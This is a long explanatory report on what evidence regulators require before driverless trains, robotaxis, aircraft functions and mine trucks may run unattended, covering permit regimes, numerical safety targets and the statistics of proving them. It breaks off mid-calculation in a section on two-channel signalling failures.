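# What evidence regulators have demanded before allowing unattended autonomous operation

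## What unattended operation is and who approves it

A vehicle or machine operates unattended when nobody, either on board or watching continuously from elsewhere, has the job of taking over in time to prevent an accident. Some metro lines have run this way for more than forty years. At the end of 2020, 48 cities had a total of 80 fully automated metro lines, according to *Automated metros*, an overview by the international association of public transport (UITP). Robotaxis now carry paying passengers in California with nobody in the driver's seat, and mining companies run haul trucks with empty cabs.

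In most of these industries, a company needs permission from a public authority before it removes the driver, and it must provide evidence that the machine will be safe without one. The evidence required varies considerably, partly for technical reasons, since a train on its own closed track meets fewer surprises than a car on a city street, and partly for legal ones, since some authorities assess a company, some a design, and some a particular service in a particular town.

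People still support unattended machines remotely, but these people are not responsible for spotting a pedestrian and braking. Controllers of an automated metro can speak to passengers and send help to a stopped train, and a robotaxi company employs staff who can advise a stuck car over a data link.

### Where the person drops out

Rail engineers describe trains by grade of automation, from GoA0 to GoA4. The Office of Rail and Road's *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), the British rail regulator's guidance on unattended passenger trains, tabulates who does what at each grade. At GoA0 the staff do nearly everything, as on a tram in street traffic. At GoA1 technical systems set a safe route and keep trains apart, and at GoA2 they also hold the train to a safe speed, but a driver still watches for people and obstacles on the track. GoA3 has no driver. The system has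 to prevent collisions, while an attendant on the train monitors its condition, handles emergencies and may work the doors. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, runs at roughly this grade. At GoA4 there is no attendant either, and automatic systems, control-centre staff or both handle emergencies.

Only GoA4 is unattended operation, because it has no staff on board. GoA3 trains have no driver to prevent a collision, but an attendant can still step in when something goes wrong on board.

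Drivers also do useful things that aren't on any list of driving tasks, such as noticing track defects and bad weather and reacting to how passengers behave. The Office of Rail and Road wants a GoA4 railway to cover these by other means, at least as well as human drivers and signallers do. For example, a driver would probably feel a derailment, so a GoA4 train must have equipment that detects one and applies the brakes.

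These grades have a limited scope. The main international standard for such railways, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Railway applications* (2009), covers only trains on an exclusive guideway, a track not shared with other traffic. It excludes intercity and main-line trains, which usually run partly through open country, unless a transport authority chooses to apply the standard to them.

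For road vehicles, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), from ISO and the engineering body SAE International, defines six SAE levels. At Level 0 a person does all the sustained driving. At Levels 1 and 2 the car helps with steering, speed or both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system does all the driving within set conditions, but a person in the car must be ready to take over when it issues a warning. The system need only keep driving for several seconds after that. At Level 4, still within set conditions, the system must reach a safe stop without human help. Level 5 removes the limit to set conditions.

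The dividing line is therefore between Level 3 and Level 4. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language glossary, explains that a person may have to drive to keep the trip safe at Level 3, but at most to reach the destination at Level 4. A car that can bring itself to a safe stop on roads with a clear shoulder, but needs its driver on roads without one, is still at Level 3.

The levels depend on the role the designers gave the person, regardless of what the person actually does. ISO and SAE International give the example of someone who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control but still counts as the driver. By the same reasoning, a Level 2 car with a sleeping driver is an attended system being misused, and no regulator has agreed to let it run unattended.

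### Four terms used in permits

An **operational design domain** is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system's makers designed it to work and in which the authorities allow it to run. In December 2022, the domain of Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, included San Francisco and portions of San Mateo County, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC)'s *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later added parts of Los Angeles, then San José, then further areas in the north and south of the state. Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain it has named.

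When a vehicle cannot safely continue a trip, it should reach a **minimal risk condition**, which ISO and SAE International define as a "stable, stopped condition". In their example, a Level 4 vehicle that has a failure in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. Their definition also allows a vehicle to stop in its lane, which has caused trouble.

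A 2022 essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society considers a car that hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so stopping in the traffic lane may be the best it can do. The essay argues that this should still count as a failure, because the road and the rest of the car would have allowed a better stop. If any stop within a system's abilities were good enough, every system that can brake to a halt would meet the test for Level 4, and Level 3 would disappear. The essay instead proposes a fixed minimum of stopping outside the traffic lanes, unless the road or a mechanical fault prevents it. It acknowledges that this can be hard to apply, because engineers cannot always say whether a part such as a brake actuator belongs to the driving system or to the rest of the vehicle.

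The dispute matters to people outside the car. San Diego's public transport agency objected to Waymo's expansion in 2026 partly because stopped robotaxis could block streets and tram tracks, citing a December 2025 power cut in San Francisco. California has kept the broad definition but requires applicants to describe how a failing car can come to a controlled stop and, as far as practicable, move a safe distance from the traffic lanes.

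A **safety driver** is a person on board during testing who can take control immediately. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* calls this person a "test driver" and places them in the driver's seat, watching both the road and the automated system. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Motional as having permission only for a "drivered pilot", so its passengers rode with a safety driver in the car. The California DMV distinguishes safety drivers from remote assistants, who can give information or a new task to a car that needs help but do not steer or brake. A person who steers or brakes from a distance is a remote driver.

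A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In California, the manufacturer must argue that its system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. If a company relies on remote assistants, for instance, its safety case must give the average and longest delays on the link between assistant and car, and describe the tests showing that the service can tolerate them.

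### Why most aircraft autopilots do not qualify

Stopping usually makes a train or car safer, but an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so any system that replaces the pilot must be able to keep flying and land, even after a failure. Ordinary autopilots do not have to do this. They hold a course, height or speed, and may disconnect and hand control to the crew when sensors disagree or conditions exceed their limits. Aviation authorities approve them on the understanding that a pilot is at the controls and watching. However many hours they fly, in SAE terms they are closer to Level 2 or 3 than to Level 4.

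A few functions come closer to unattended operation. One is automatic landing in thick fog. The pilots are still in their seats, but in the last seconds before touchdown they may not have enough time or see enough of the runway to correct a fault, so the equipment has to be reliable enough to finish the landing. Another is the emergency landing system now available on some small aircraft, which selects an airport and lands there after the pilot becomes incapacitated. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified one in 2020.

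### Four legal forms of permission

Under **accreditation**, the regulator judges the organisation that will run the service. Australia's Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator (ONRSR) accredits rail operators that can demonstrate the competence and capacity to manage their own safety risks, and normally decides within six months. The same system covers Sydney's driverless metro and ordinary trains. ONRSR says accreditation does not mean it has endorsed an operator's safety management system, technology or working methods, which it continues to oversee afterwards. Accreditation is therefore not proof that the regulator found an operator's driverless trains safe.

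In **type approval**, the authority examines a product, and its approval covers every copy the manufacturer builds to the same design. The European Union approves road vehicles this way. It has admitted driverless vehicles for specific uses since 2022, according to a draft EU regulation found on the page *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026) from Europalov, a Norwegian service that tracks EU law. It admitted them under a small-series scheme, which ties the exemptions to the number of vehicles registered. In March 2026, the European Commission amended the technical rules with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Aircraft makers likewise need a type certificate, from the FAA in the United States or from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

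Type approval can also be valid across borders, because countries that belong to a 1958 United Nations agreement recognise one another's approvals under shared technical regulations. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN forum for vehicle rules voted on 24 June 2026 for the first such regulation on fully driverless systems. It would require manufacturers to present a safety case and run a safety management system, meaning their own procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risk. In a notice about the draft, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Since the draft reached the Secretary-General on 28 July, it cannot become final before late January 2027.

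California grants robotaxi permits **to a company for an area**, and two agencies share the decision. The DMV decides whether the cars may drive on public roads. A manufacturer must test first with safety drivers and then without them before applying for commercial use, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The CPUC decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. For driverless service, it requires a passenger safety plan that covers, for example, how riders reach a human and what staff do about a hostile person outside the car.

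Waymo's latest expansion shows how the division works. The DMV approved the new areas and a new vehicle, the Ojai, on 21 November 2025. Waymo sent the CPUC a revised passenger plan in January 2026. In May, CPUC staff asked for more information on how the company keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and how it protects riders during large disruptions. They approved the plan on 14 August. They rejected the San Diego agency's protest without ruling on whether robotaxis would block its trams. They replied that the DMV was responsible for safe driving and that a local say over robotaxis was a question for the commission's rulemaking. In California, the manufacturer must notify local authorities in writing of the roads, dates and hours of operation, but it does not need their consent.

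Finally, a company may need no approval beforehand and have only a **general duty** to operate safely, as in much of mining. In Western Australia, where iron-ore mines use large fleets of driverless haul trucks, the mine operator must reduce risks to workers as far as is reasonably practicable, but generally needs no separate licence to automate the trucks. Inspectors can examine the operator's work and intervene, but the operator decides when the evidence is good enough to start. Similar duties exist alongside other forms of permission. In Britain, according to the Office of Rail and Road, anyone planning a railway at GoA2 or above must carry out a comprehensive risk assessment under general safety law.

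| Sector | Approving body | Form of permission | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless trains (Australia) | ONRSR | Accreditation of the operator | Competence and capacity to manage safety risks |
| Driverless road vehicles (European Union) | National type-approval authorities, under EU rules | Type approval of the vehicle and its driving system | Technical documents, tests, audit of the manufacturer's safety management |
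| Robotaxis (California) | DMV for driving, CPUC for paid passenger service | Permit for a company, its vehicles and an area | Test miles, safety case, passenger safety plan |
| Automatic landing of aircraft | FAA or EASA | Type certificate for the aircraft and its equipment | Failure analysis, simulation, flight tests |
| Driverless mine trucks (Western Australia) | Generally none in advance | General duty on the mine operator | The operator's own risk assessment and records |

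## How safe the system must be shown to be

An applicant has to meet what safety engineers call the acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk that the system must not exceed. Aviation and rail authorities express it in failures per hour. French law compares a new system with existing ones, and the new United Nations rules compare a driverless vehicle with a good human driver. Australian rail law sets no level, but imposes a duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable.

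### Numbers for aircraft and trains

For large aeroplanes, the FAA and EASA require any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause one. A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The rule, numbered 25.1309 in both authorities' codes, gives no figure, but EASA's guidance on it defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less, which is at most about one occurrence in a billion hours.

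The 10⁻⁹ figure is based on accident records and an estimate of how many ways an aircraft can fail. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of these. New designs were to be no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one such accident in ten million hours. Nobody could calculate the total until a design was complete, so the authorities assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each one-hundredth of that allowance, or 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA's guidance sets a much looser limit of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for the lightest single-engined piston aircraft, partly because a stricter limit would keep useful safety equipment out of cheap aeroplanes.

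Railway engineers use a tolerable hazard rate, the highest rate per hour allowed for a given dangerous failure, such as a signalling system indicating that the track ahead is clear when it is occupied. Under the European signalling standard EN 50129, a function with a tolerable hazard rate between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour must meet safety integrity level 4, the strictest grade.

EU Regulation 402/2013, on risk assessment for railways, lets the applicant choose among three ways of showing that a hazard is under control:

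- **Codes of practice.** The applicant follows a recognised standard that already deals with the hazard.
- **A reference system.** The applicant shows that the new system is as safe as a similar one, which must have a good record in service and still qualify for approval today.
- **Explicit risk estimation.** The applicant works out how often the hazard would occur and how much harm it would do, then compares the result with a criterion.

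Only explicit risk estimation requires a numerical threshold, and a 2015 amendment set two for technical failures. If a failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths, the applicant need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per operating hour or less. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the threshold is 10⁻⁷. The regulation applies to main-line railways. EU railway safety law excludes metros, where nearly all GoA4 trains run, so national authorities decide what evidence a driverless metro needs, often using the same methods.

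### Comparison with what already runs

France requires the designers of a new tram, metro or other guided transport system to make it at least as safe overall for passengers, staff and third parties as existing systems that provide a comparable service. This principle is known as *globalement au moins équivalent* ("overall at least equivalent"). A 2021 decree extended it to automated road transport, such as driverless shuttles.

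The word "overall" lets an applicant offset one risk against another. A driverless metro might be slower to evacuate than one with drivers but have platform doors that stop people falling onto the track. The rule also becomes stricter over time, as safer systems become available for comparison. Its weak point is the choice of comparison. The first driverless bus in a town has no driverless predecessor, so somebody must decide whether to compare it with an ordinary bus, a tram or a taxi.

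EU law requires driverless road vehicles to be free of unreasonable risk, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines as risk higher than with "a manually driven vehicle in comparable transportation services and situations". The manufacturer chooses its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven" vehicles and the state of the technology. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, based on accident data for cars, buses, coaches and trucks. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk. The European Commission left both the definition and the footnote unchanged when it amended the regulation in March 2026.

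A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means one death in ten million hours. A vehicle averaging 50 km/h would cover 500 million km in that time, or about 310 million miles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle safety regulator, estimates that about 1.2 people died per 100 million vehicle miles on American roads in 2024, or one per 83 million miles. Early estimates for 2025 were lower, at about 1.1 per 100 million. The European figure is between three and four times as strict as the American average.

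The advantage shrinks at lower speeds, because the criterion is per hour and the American statistic is per mile. A robotaxi averaging 25 km/h in city traffic would cover 155 million miles in its ten million hours, so the European figure would be less than twice as strict. Pedestrians also make up a larger share of deaths on city streets than on motorways, and high-speed crashes account for a smaller share, so neither national average is quite the right comparison for a robotaxi.

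Even a strict rate permits deaths once a fleet is large. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency count of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025 and a forecast of at least 700,000 worldwide by 2035. If each robotaxi ran 15 hours a day and exactly met the European figure, the 2025 fleet would be involved in about four deaths a year and the 2035 fleet in about 380.

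Governments voted for the UN rules in June 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules' central principle is that a system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since crash statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

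Proposed guidance leaves it largely to manufacturers to define "competent and careful". According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the phrase is a general concept, and manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, including any differences between countries. They may model a reference driver, compare the vehicle's behaviour with what good drivers do, or combine methods. The guidance does not presume that any approach is better than another.

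An earlier UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, gives an example of a reference driver. In its model for motorway cut-ins, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds more to begin braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. If that driver could have avoided the collision, the automated system must avoid it too. This requirement is precise enough to test, but it covers only a few kinds of motorway conflict. No similar model exists for judging whether a child on the pavement is about to run into the road.

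### What is practicable and what is reasonable

Australia's Rail Safety National Law requires operators to eliminate risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" and to minimise those they cannot eliminate. In deciding what is practicable, operators must weigh how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, what they know or ought to know about the risk, and which remedies are available and suitable. They must consider cost last, including whether it is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

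The operator's evidence is therefore a record of the options it considered and its reasons for rejecting any of them. An operator whose driverless trains are as safe as ordinary trains may still be in breach if an affordable obstacle detector would have made them safer. A considerable risk can be lawful if nothing practicable would reduce it. The test doesn't need accident statistics, so it suits a new technology, but it gives the public no figure for the remaining risk.

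In California, a manufacturer must argue that its system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term that the definitions in the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* do not include. The manufacturer must also certify that it has tested the vehicles and "is satisfied" that they are safe for public roads, so its own judgement forms part of the evidence. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts on the safety case.

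Vehicle regulation has long used the term "unreasonable risk." The federal vehicle safety law uses it to define motor vehicle safety, and ISO 26262, the industry's standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, defines the term as risk judged unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. Engineers can't determine from either definition when they have tested enough.

The state requires most manufacturers to complete at least 50,000 autonomous miles on public roads, throughout the intended operational design domain, before applying for a first deployment permit. Makers of heavy trucks must complete 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one.

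### The rule of three

Suppose a system has a constant probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that remains plausible after a perfect run, statisticians look for the value at which a perfect run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0, and for small *p* the left-hand side is close to −*np*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result, known as the rule of three, gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised it among doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can rule out, with 95% confidence, only a death rate above about 3%. The rule also applies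 when *n* is a number of hours or miles.

If a car drives California's minimum of 50,000 miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is therefore one per 16,700 miles, about 5,000 times the American average. Testing over that distance can reveal that a car often gets stuck or brakes for no reason, but it cannot show that the car kills fewer people than human drivers do. The million miles required of a heavy truck would still leave the bound at about 250 times the average.

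The table applies the rule to each numerical target. The last column assumes 1,000 identical aircraft, trains or cars running day and night.

| Target | Failure-free exposure needed | Time for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft: 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | 3 billion flight hours | About 340 years |
| EU railways: 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, for failures that could kill many people | 3 billion operating hours | About 340 years |
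| Railway function at safety integrity level 4: below 10⁻⁸ per hour | 300 million hours | About 34 years |
| EU railways: 10⁻⁷ per operating hour, for failures that could kill very few people | 30 million operating hours | About 3.4 years |
| EU driverless road vehicles: 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour (indicative) | 30 million hours, or 930 million miles at 50 km/h | About 3.4 years |
| For comparison, the 2024 US road death rate: 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million miles | About 11 months at 50 km/h |

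These are minimums. A single failure raises the required exposure by more than half, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7. The calculation also assumes that test conditions match real service and that nobody changes the system during testing. A company that updates its driving software every few weeks must either restart the count with each update or argue that the new version is no worse than the old one.

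Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made this calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using a slightly lower death rate, they got 275 million failure-free miles, which would take 100 test cars about 12 years of driving round the clock at 25 miles per hour. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before a launch. Commercial fleets have since become large enough to drive hundreds of millions of miles, but only after regulators let them start operating.

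### Why tests cannot show one in a billion

Even a large fleet does not help show that a system meets the aviation figure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined possible shortcuts, such as testing the software, repairing each fault and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. They argued that the last and rarest faults take so long to appear that the extrapolation would extend far beyond any data.

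Engineers might instead have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote on the result. If each of two versions failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, both would fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that showing two versions to be independent at the level of 10⁻⁹ would take as much testing as engineers had hoped to avoid.

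Bev Littlewood of City University in London and Lorenzo Strigini, then at a research institute in Pisa, reached a similar conclusion from probability theory in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They considered an observer who starts with no strong opinion about a program and sees it run for *t* hours without failing. Under one standard way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is

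*t* / (*t* + *s*)

If *s* equals *t*, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give an even chance of another thousand, but almost no information about the next billion. After a short test, an observer can be confident of a billion hours without failure only if they were nearly that confident beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini then considered possible grounds for such prior confidence, including careful development methods, experience with similar products and mathematical proof. They thought these valuable, but found no sound way to turn them into a figure as small as 10⁻⁹.

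Aviation authorities treat 10⁻⁹ as a design target and do not claim to have demonstrated it by testing. Engineers combine measured failure rates for physical parts with an analysis of how failures spread, and they add backups so that no single fault is catastrophic. They do not assign a failure rate to software. Instead, DO-178C, the software standard that the authorities accept, prescribes how rigorously developers must specify, review and test a program according to the harm it could do. DO-178C warns that meeting its strictest level does not imply any particular failure rate.

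This reply largely concedes the statistical point. At the time of approval, the authority has a calculation for the hardware and a disciplined process for the software, and confidence in both rests on decades of airline service. Littlewood and John Rushby later strengthened the case for such arguments in a 2012 paper on systems with two different channels. They proposed that if a program is simple enough, verification can support a claim that it probably has no faults, and a program without faults does not become riskier over a billion hours.

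That works best for a short program with a complete specification, such as one that cuts power to a train above a set speed. It is much harder to apply to a car's perception software, which learns to recognize pedestrians from examples, because nobody can write a complete specification of a pedestrian to check the software against.

A design argument also depends on engineers identifying the dangerous failures correctly. Boeing's safety analysis of the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would quickly counter an erroneous nose-down command from a new flight-control function, and so rated that failure as less than catastrophic. Boeing therefore did not apply the strictest requirements to it, including the 10⁻⁹ target, and the function could act on a single faulty sensor. The function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

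### The dispute over vague standards

Governments mostly chose not to put a numerical safety target or a fixed set of tests in the UN rules. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the UN vehicle forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on company procedures, safety cases and monitoring in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026).

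The case for this approach is that the technology is changing and the rules have to work in very different legal systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft lets countries fit it to their own law and neither sets quantitative performance requirements nor mandates a particular technology. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) also supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. A test that suits today's sensors could be irrelevant to the next generation, and developers can tune a system to a published list of scenarios without making it safer in others.

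American carmakers supported adopting the rules but objected to the wording. In comments to NHTSA, their trade body, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), complained that the "competent and careful" standard "lacks objective measurement criteria". It said the draft did not define the human baseline or explain how a company could show that it had matched it. The draft also set no point at which validation would be "sufficient", so testing might never end. The group also objected to a requirement that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions", which it considered impossible to guarantee given blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of braking.

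Much of this disagreement comes from American law. In Europe, an approval authority decides whether the evidence is good enough, so its decisions can give meaning to a broad phrase. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal safety standards must be objective enough for a company to determine whether it complies. A standard that depends on an official's judgement fits this system badly, because no official judges compliance before the sale.

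As an alternative, carmakers represented by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for measurable, scenario-based criteria. But they also asked NHTSA to rewrite the absolute requirements around "unreasonable risk", which is no easier to measure than "competent and careful". The "unreasonable risk" standard would, however, allow for collisions that no driver could have prevented.

Regulators can combine broad and exact criteria. Alongside its general comparison with manual driving, the European Commission requires a driverless vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. For automated parking, where the speed limit is 30 km/h, the Commission in 2026 required the vehicle to avoid hitting anything in its path. An absolute rule is more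 realistic at parking speeds because a car can stop within a few metres. China, too, told the UN forum that its national regulation would add more detailed provisions to the global text.

With exact criteria like these, regulators can fail an applicant before launch, at least in the situations the criteria list. They can't test a newcomer against an overall limit such as 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, because no newcomer has 30 million hours of service, but they can check it once a fleet is large. They can check "competent and careful" only if they hold the manufacturer to a baseline stated before the crash data arrive. Otherwise, a company with disappointing results could choose a more favourable group of human drivers for comparison.

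## Hazard analysis and calculated failure rates: driverless metros

A new metro line has no service record, and demonstrating the strictest rail safety targets would take billions of failure-free hours, more than any test programme could provide. Authorities therefore judge a driverless metro largely from documents. The builder lists what could go wrong without a driver, chooses safeguards, calculates how often those safeguards could fail, and submits the work to an outside assessor. Tests then show whether the finished railway behaves as described.

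### Listing what the driver did

Most builders start from IEC's international standard for automated metros, whose 2009 edition is still current. The standard divides the work of drivers and attendants into functions, such as watching the track, supervising boarding and dealing with emergencies, and lists the dangerous situations and possible safeguards for each. None of the safeguards is compulsory. The railway authority decides which risks are tolerable, in agreement with the safety regulator. IEC describes its list as a minimum, and every new line also needs its own analysis because a new design or site can create dangers that IEC did not foresee.

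Listing the hazards of a driverless metro is feasible because tunnels, viaducts and fences keep out most of what a driver on an open road has to watch for.

In 2011, IEC published the hazard analysis behind the standard as a technical report. The working group drew on automated lines in North America, Europe and Asia. For each hazard, the group identified the causes, the trigger that makes it dangerous, the resulting accident and the safeguards that could replace the missing staff. The group did not say which safeguards a line needs, and IEC warns against using the analysis without considering the particular system and the local safety culture.

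The table below follows two hazards through those steps. The safeguards are from IEC's standard, and the other entries are illustrations.

| Step | Person on the track | Passenger caught in a door |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Somebody is in the path of trains | A door holds a passenger or their clothing |
| Possible causes | A fall, a jump, a walk into the tunnel, an escape from a stopped train | The door does not sense a thin object, or a faulty switch reports it as closed |
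| Trigger | A train approaches | The control system orders departure |
| Accident | The train hits the person | The train drags the passenger |
| Possible safeguards | Platform doors, intrusion detectors, barriers along the track | Door-closed supervision, a train that cannot move during boarding, an emergency stop |

### A person on the track

People get onto metro tracks about once per million passenger journeys, according to Community of Metros' *Enhancing Platform Safety without Platform Doors*, a study by a group of metros that compare their performance. On average, 65% of these intrusions are deliberate. Metroselskabet, which owns Copenhagen's metro, expected about 122 million journeys in 2020, according to its 2019 announcement *The M3 line is authorised to carry passengers*. At the average rate, a network of that size with open platforms would have an intrusion every three days. If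 its detectors missed one in a thousand intrusions, someone would be on the track undetected about once every eight years.

Platform screen doors are glass walls along the platform edge, with doors that line up with the train's. Community of Metros found that they remove the risk of track intrusion. It also found that 70% of its members have few or none, because they are expensive and difficult to fit into existing stations. The doors are much more common on fully automated lines, where nearly 80% of stations had them by 2016.

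Nuremberg's U3, which opened in 2008 as Germany's first driverless metro line, has no platform doors. Engineers instead developed a system to detect people on the track beside the platform, according to PB Consult's *Unattended Automated Metro Nuremberg*. If someone falls, the system brakes an approaching train. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, describes other sensors that raise an alarm when anyone enters the tunnel.

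A detector can react only after someone has fallen onto the track. A train that enters a station at 40 km/h and brakes at 1.3 m/s² needs about 47 metres to stop, plus 11 if the equipment takes a second to respond. It will hit someone who falls 30 metres ahead, as would a train with an alert driver. The case for detectors is therefore that they do at least as well as a driver. A study for the Danish Ministry of Transport made this case for a driverless version of Copenhagen's suburban railway, citing experience on other driverless lines.

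That would satisfy an authority that asks only for equivalence with a staffed line, but an Australian operator would also have to explain why it had not installed doors.

### A passenger caught in a door

On an automated metro, the control system opens the doors only when the train has stopped in the right place and prevents it from leaving while any door is open, according to *Who drives the driverless train?*, an account by the manufacturer Alstom. These controls can still leave passengers at risk, because a door can close on a bag strap and register as locked, and a door sensor doesn't detect a small child who has slipped between the train and the platform.

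At Finchley Road station in London in the early 2010s, the automatic system wrongly cleared a Jubilee line train to leave while a child was beneath the platform edge, according to Railway Technology's *London Underground*. The line was semi-automatic, so a driver made a last visual check and saw a hand reaching up from the track. The account comes from Mick Whelan, the leader of a drivers' union with an interest in keeping drivers, but it identifies a specific weakness in the equipment. An unattended line has no driver to make that check, so it needs another safeguard, such as a narrower gap at the platform edge or sensors that monitor it.

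Safeguards can also create hazards. A passenger can be trapped between the platform doors and the train, and the IEC lists further safeguards for that space. In January 2022, an elderly passenger died after platform doors caught her at a station on Shanghai's Line 15, a line built for driverless trains.

Control centre staff deal with what happens after a train stops. If it stalls in a tunnel, for example, passengers may force the doors and walk along the track. Controllers then have to halt other trains, cut the power and send help. The IEC's safeguards therefore include written rules for rescue, fire, vandalism and removing stranded trains. An analysis of the equipment alone would leave out much of what replaces an attendant.

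### Integrity levels and the EN 50126 family

European builders turn the hazard list into engineering requirements using standards from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body. EN 50126 sets out the safety work for a railway from concept to scrapping. EN 50129 covers electronic signalling and the contents of its safety case. EN 50128 covers software, and CENELEC published a replacement, EN 50716, in 2023.

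A presentation at a conference of the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers, IRSE (2019), describes the usual sequence of a supplier's safety work. Engineers analyse the hazards and assign safety integrity levels while they are writing the requirements. During design, they work out how each part could fail and make it fail safely. After testing, they assess the remaining risk and give the customer a list of conditions for using the equipment safely. They keep a hazard log throughout, so a reader can trace each hazard to its safeguard and the evidence for that safeguard.

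The strictest grade, SIL 4, normally applies to automatic train protection, which keeps trains apart and enforces speed limits. A separate system drives the train and can often have a lower grade, because train protection will stop the train if the driving system issues a dangerous command. Engineers can therefore concentrate their most demanding work on train protection, which is relatively small and has a task that is easy to specify.

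SIL 4 covers random faults, such as a worn-out component, and systematic faults, such as a programming error, which are present from the start. As in aviation, engineers calculate a failure rate only for the random faults and rely on a disciplined development process to control the systematic ones.

Union Switch & Signal, the signalling supplier for Copenhagen's first metro, developed or rewrote all its safety software to meet the EN 50128 standard, according to Intelligent Transport's *Copenhagen Metro*. The company took six years to get its train protection equipment certified. It said the assessment covered systematic and random faults, in an announcement reposted by BLET, the American locomotive engineers' union.

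Engineers on Paris's Line 14, which opened driverless in 1998, went further to prevent programming errors by using the B method. In this method, developers derive a program from a mathematical specification and prove that each step preserves it. The proofs can establish that the program meets the specification, but not that the specification is right.

### Two channels and a shared fault

Signalling engineers often meet a very low failure-rate limit by using two computers, or channels, that must agree before a train may move. For example, each channel might check that the doors are locked, and begin to give a false "locked" signal at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The system might take a time τ of one hour to detect a fault and stop the train. If the other channel also fails during that hour, the train could move with its doors unlocked.

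Either channel can fail first, so first failures occur at a rate of 2λ. The chance that the other fails within the next hour is about λτ. If the failures are independent, the rate at which both channels become faulty together is

2λ × λτ = 2λ²τ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

A system of two fairly ordinary computers apparently has a failure rate one fifth of the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. At that rate, in a fleet of 100 trains running 20 hours a day, both computers would fail together about once in 7,000 years.

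Now suppose that 1% of each channel's failures strike both at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and write the shared fraction as β. A power surge could cause one, or a technician who enters the same wrong setting twice. Double failures from shared causes then occur at a rate of

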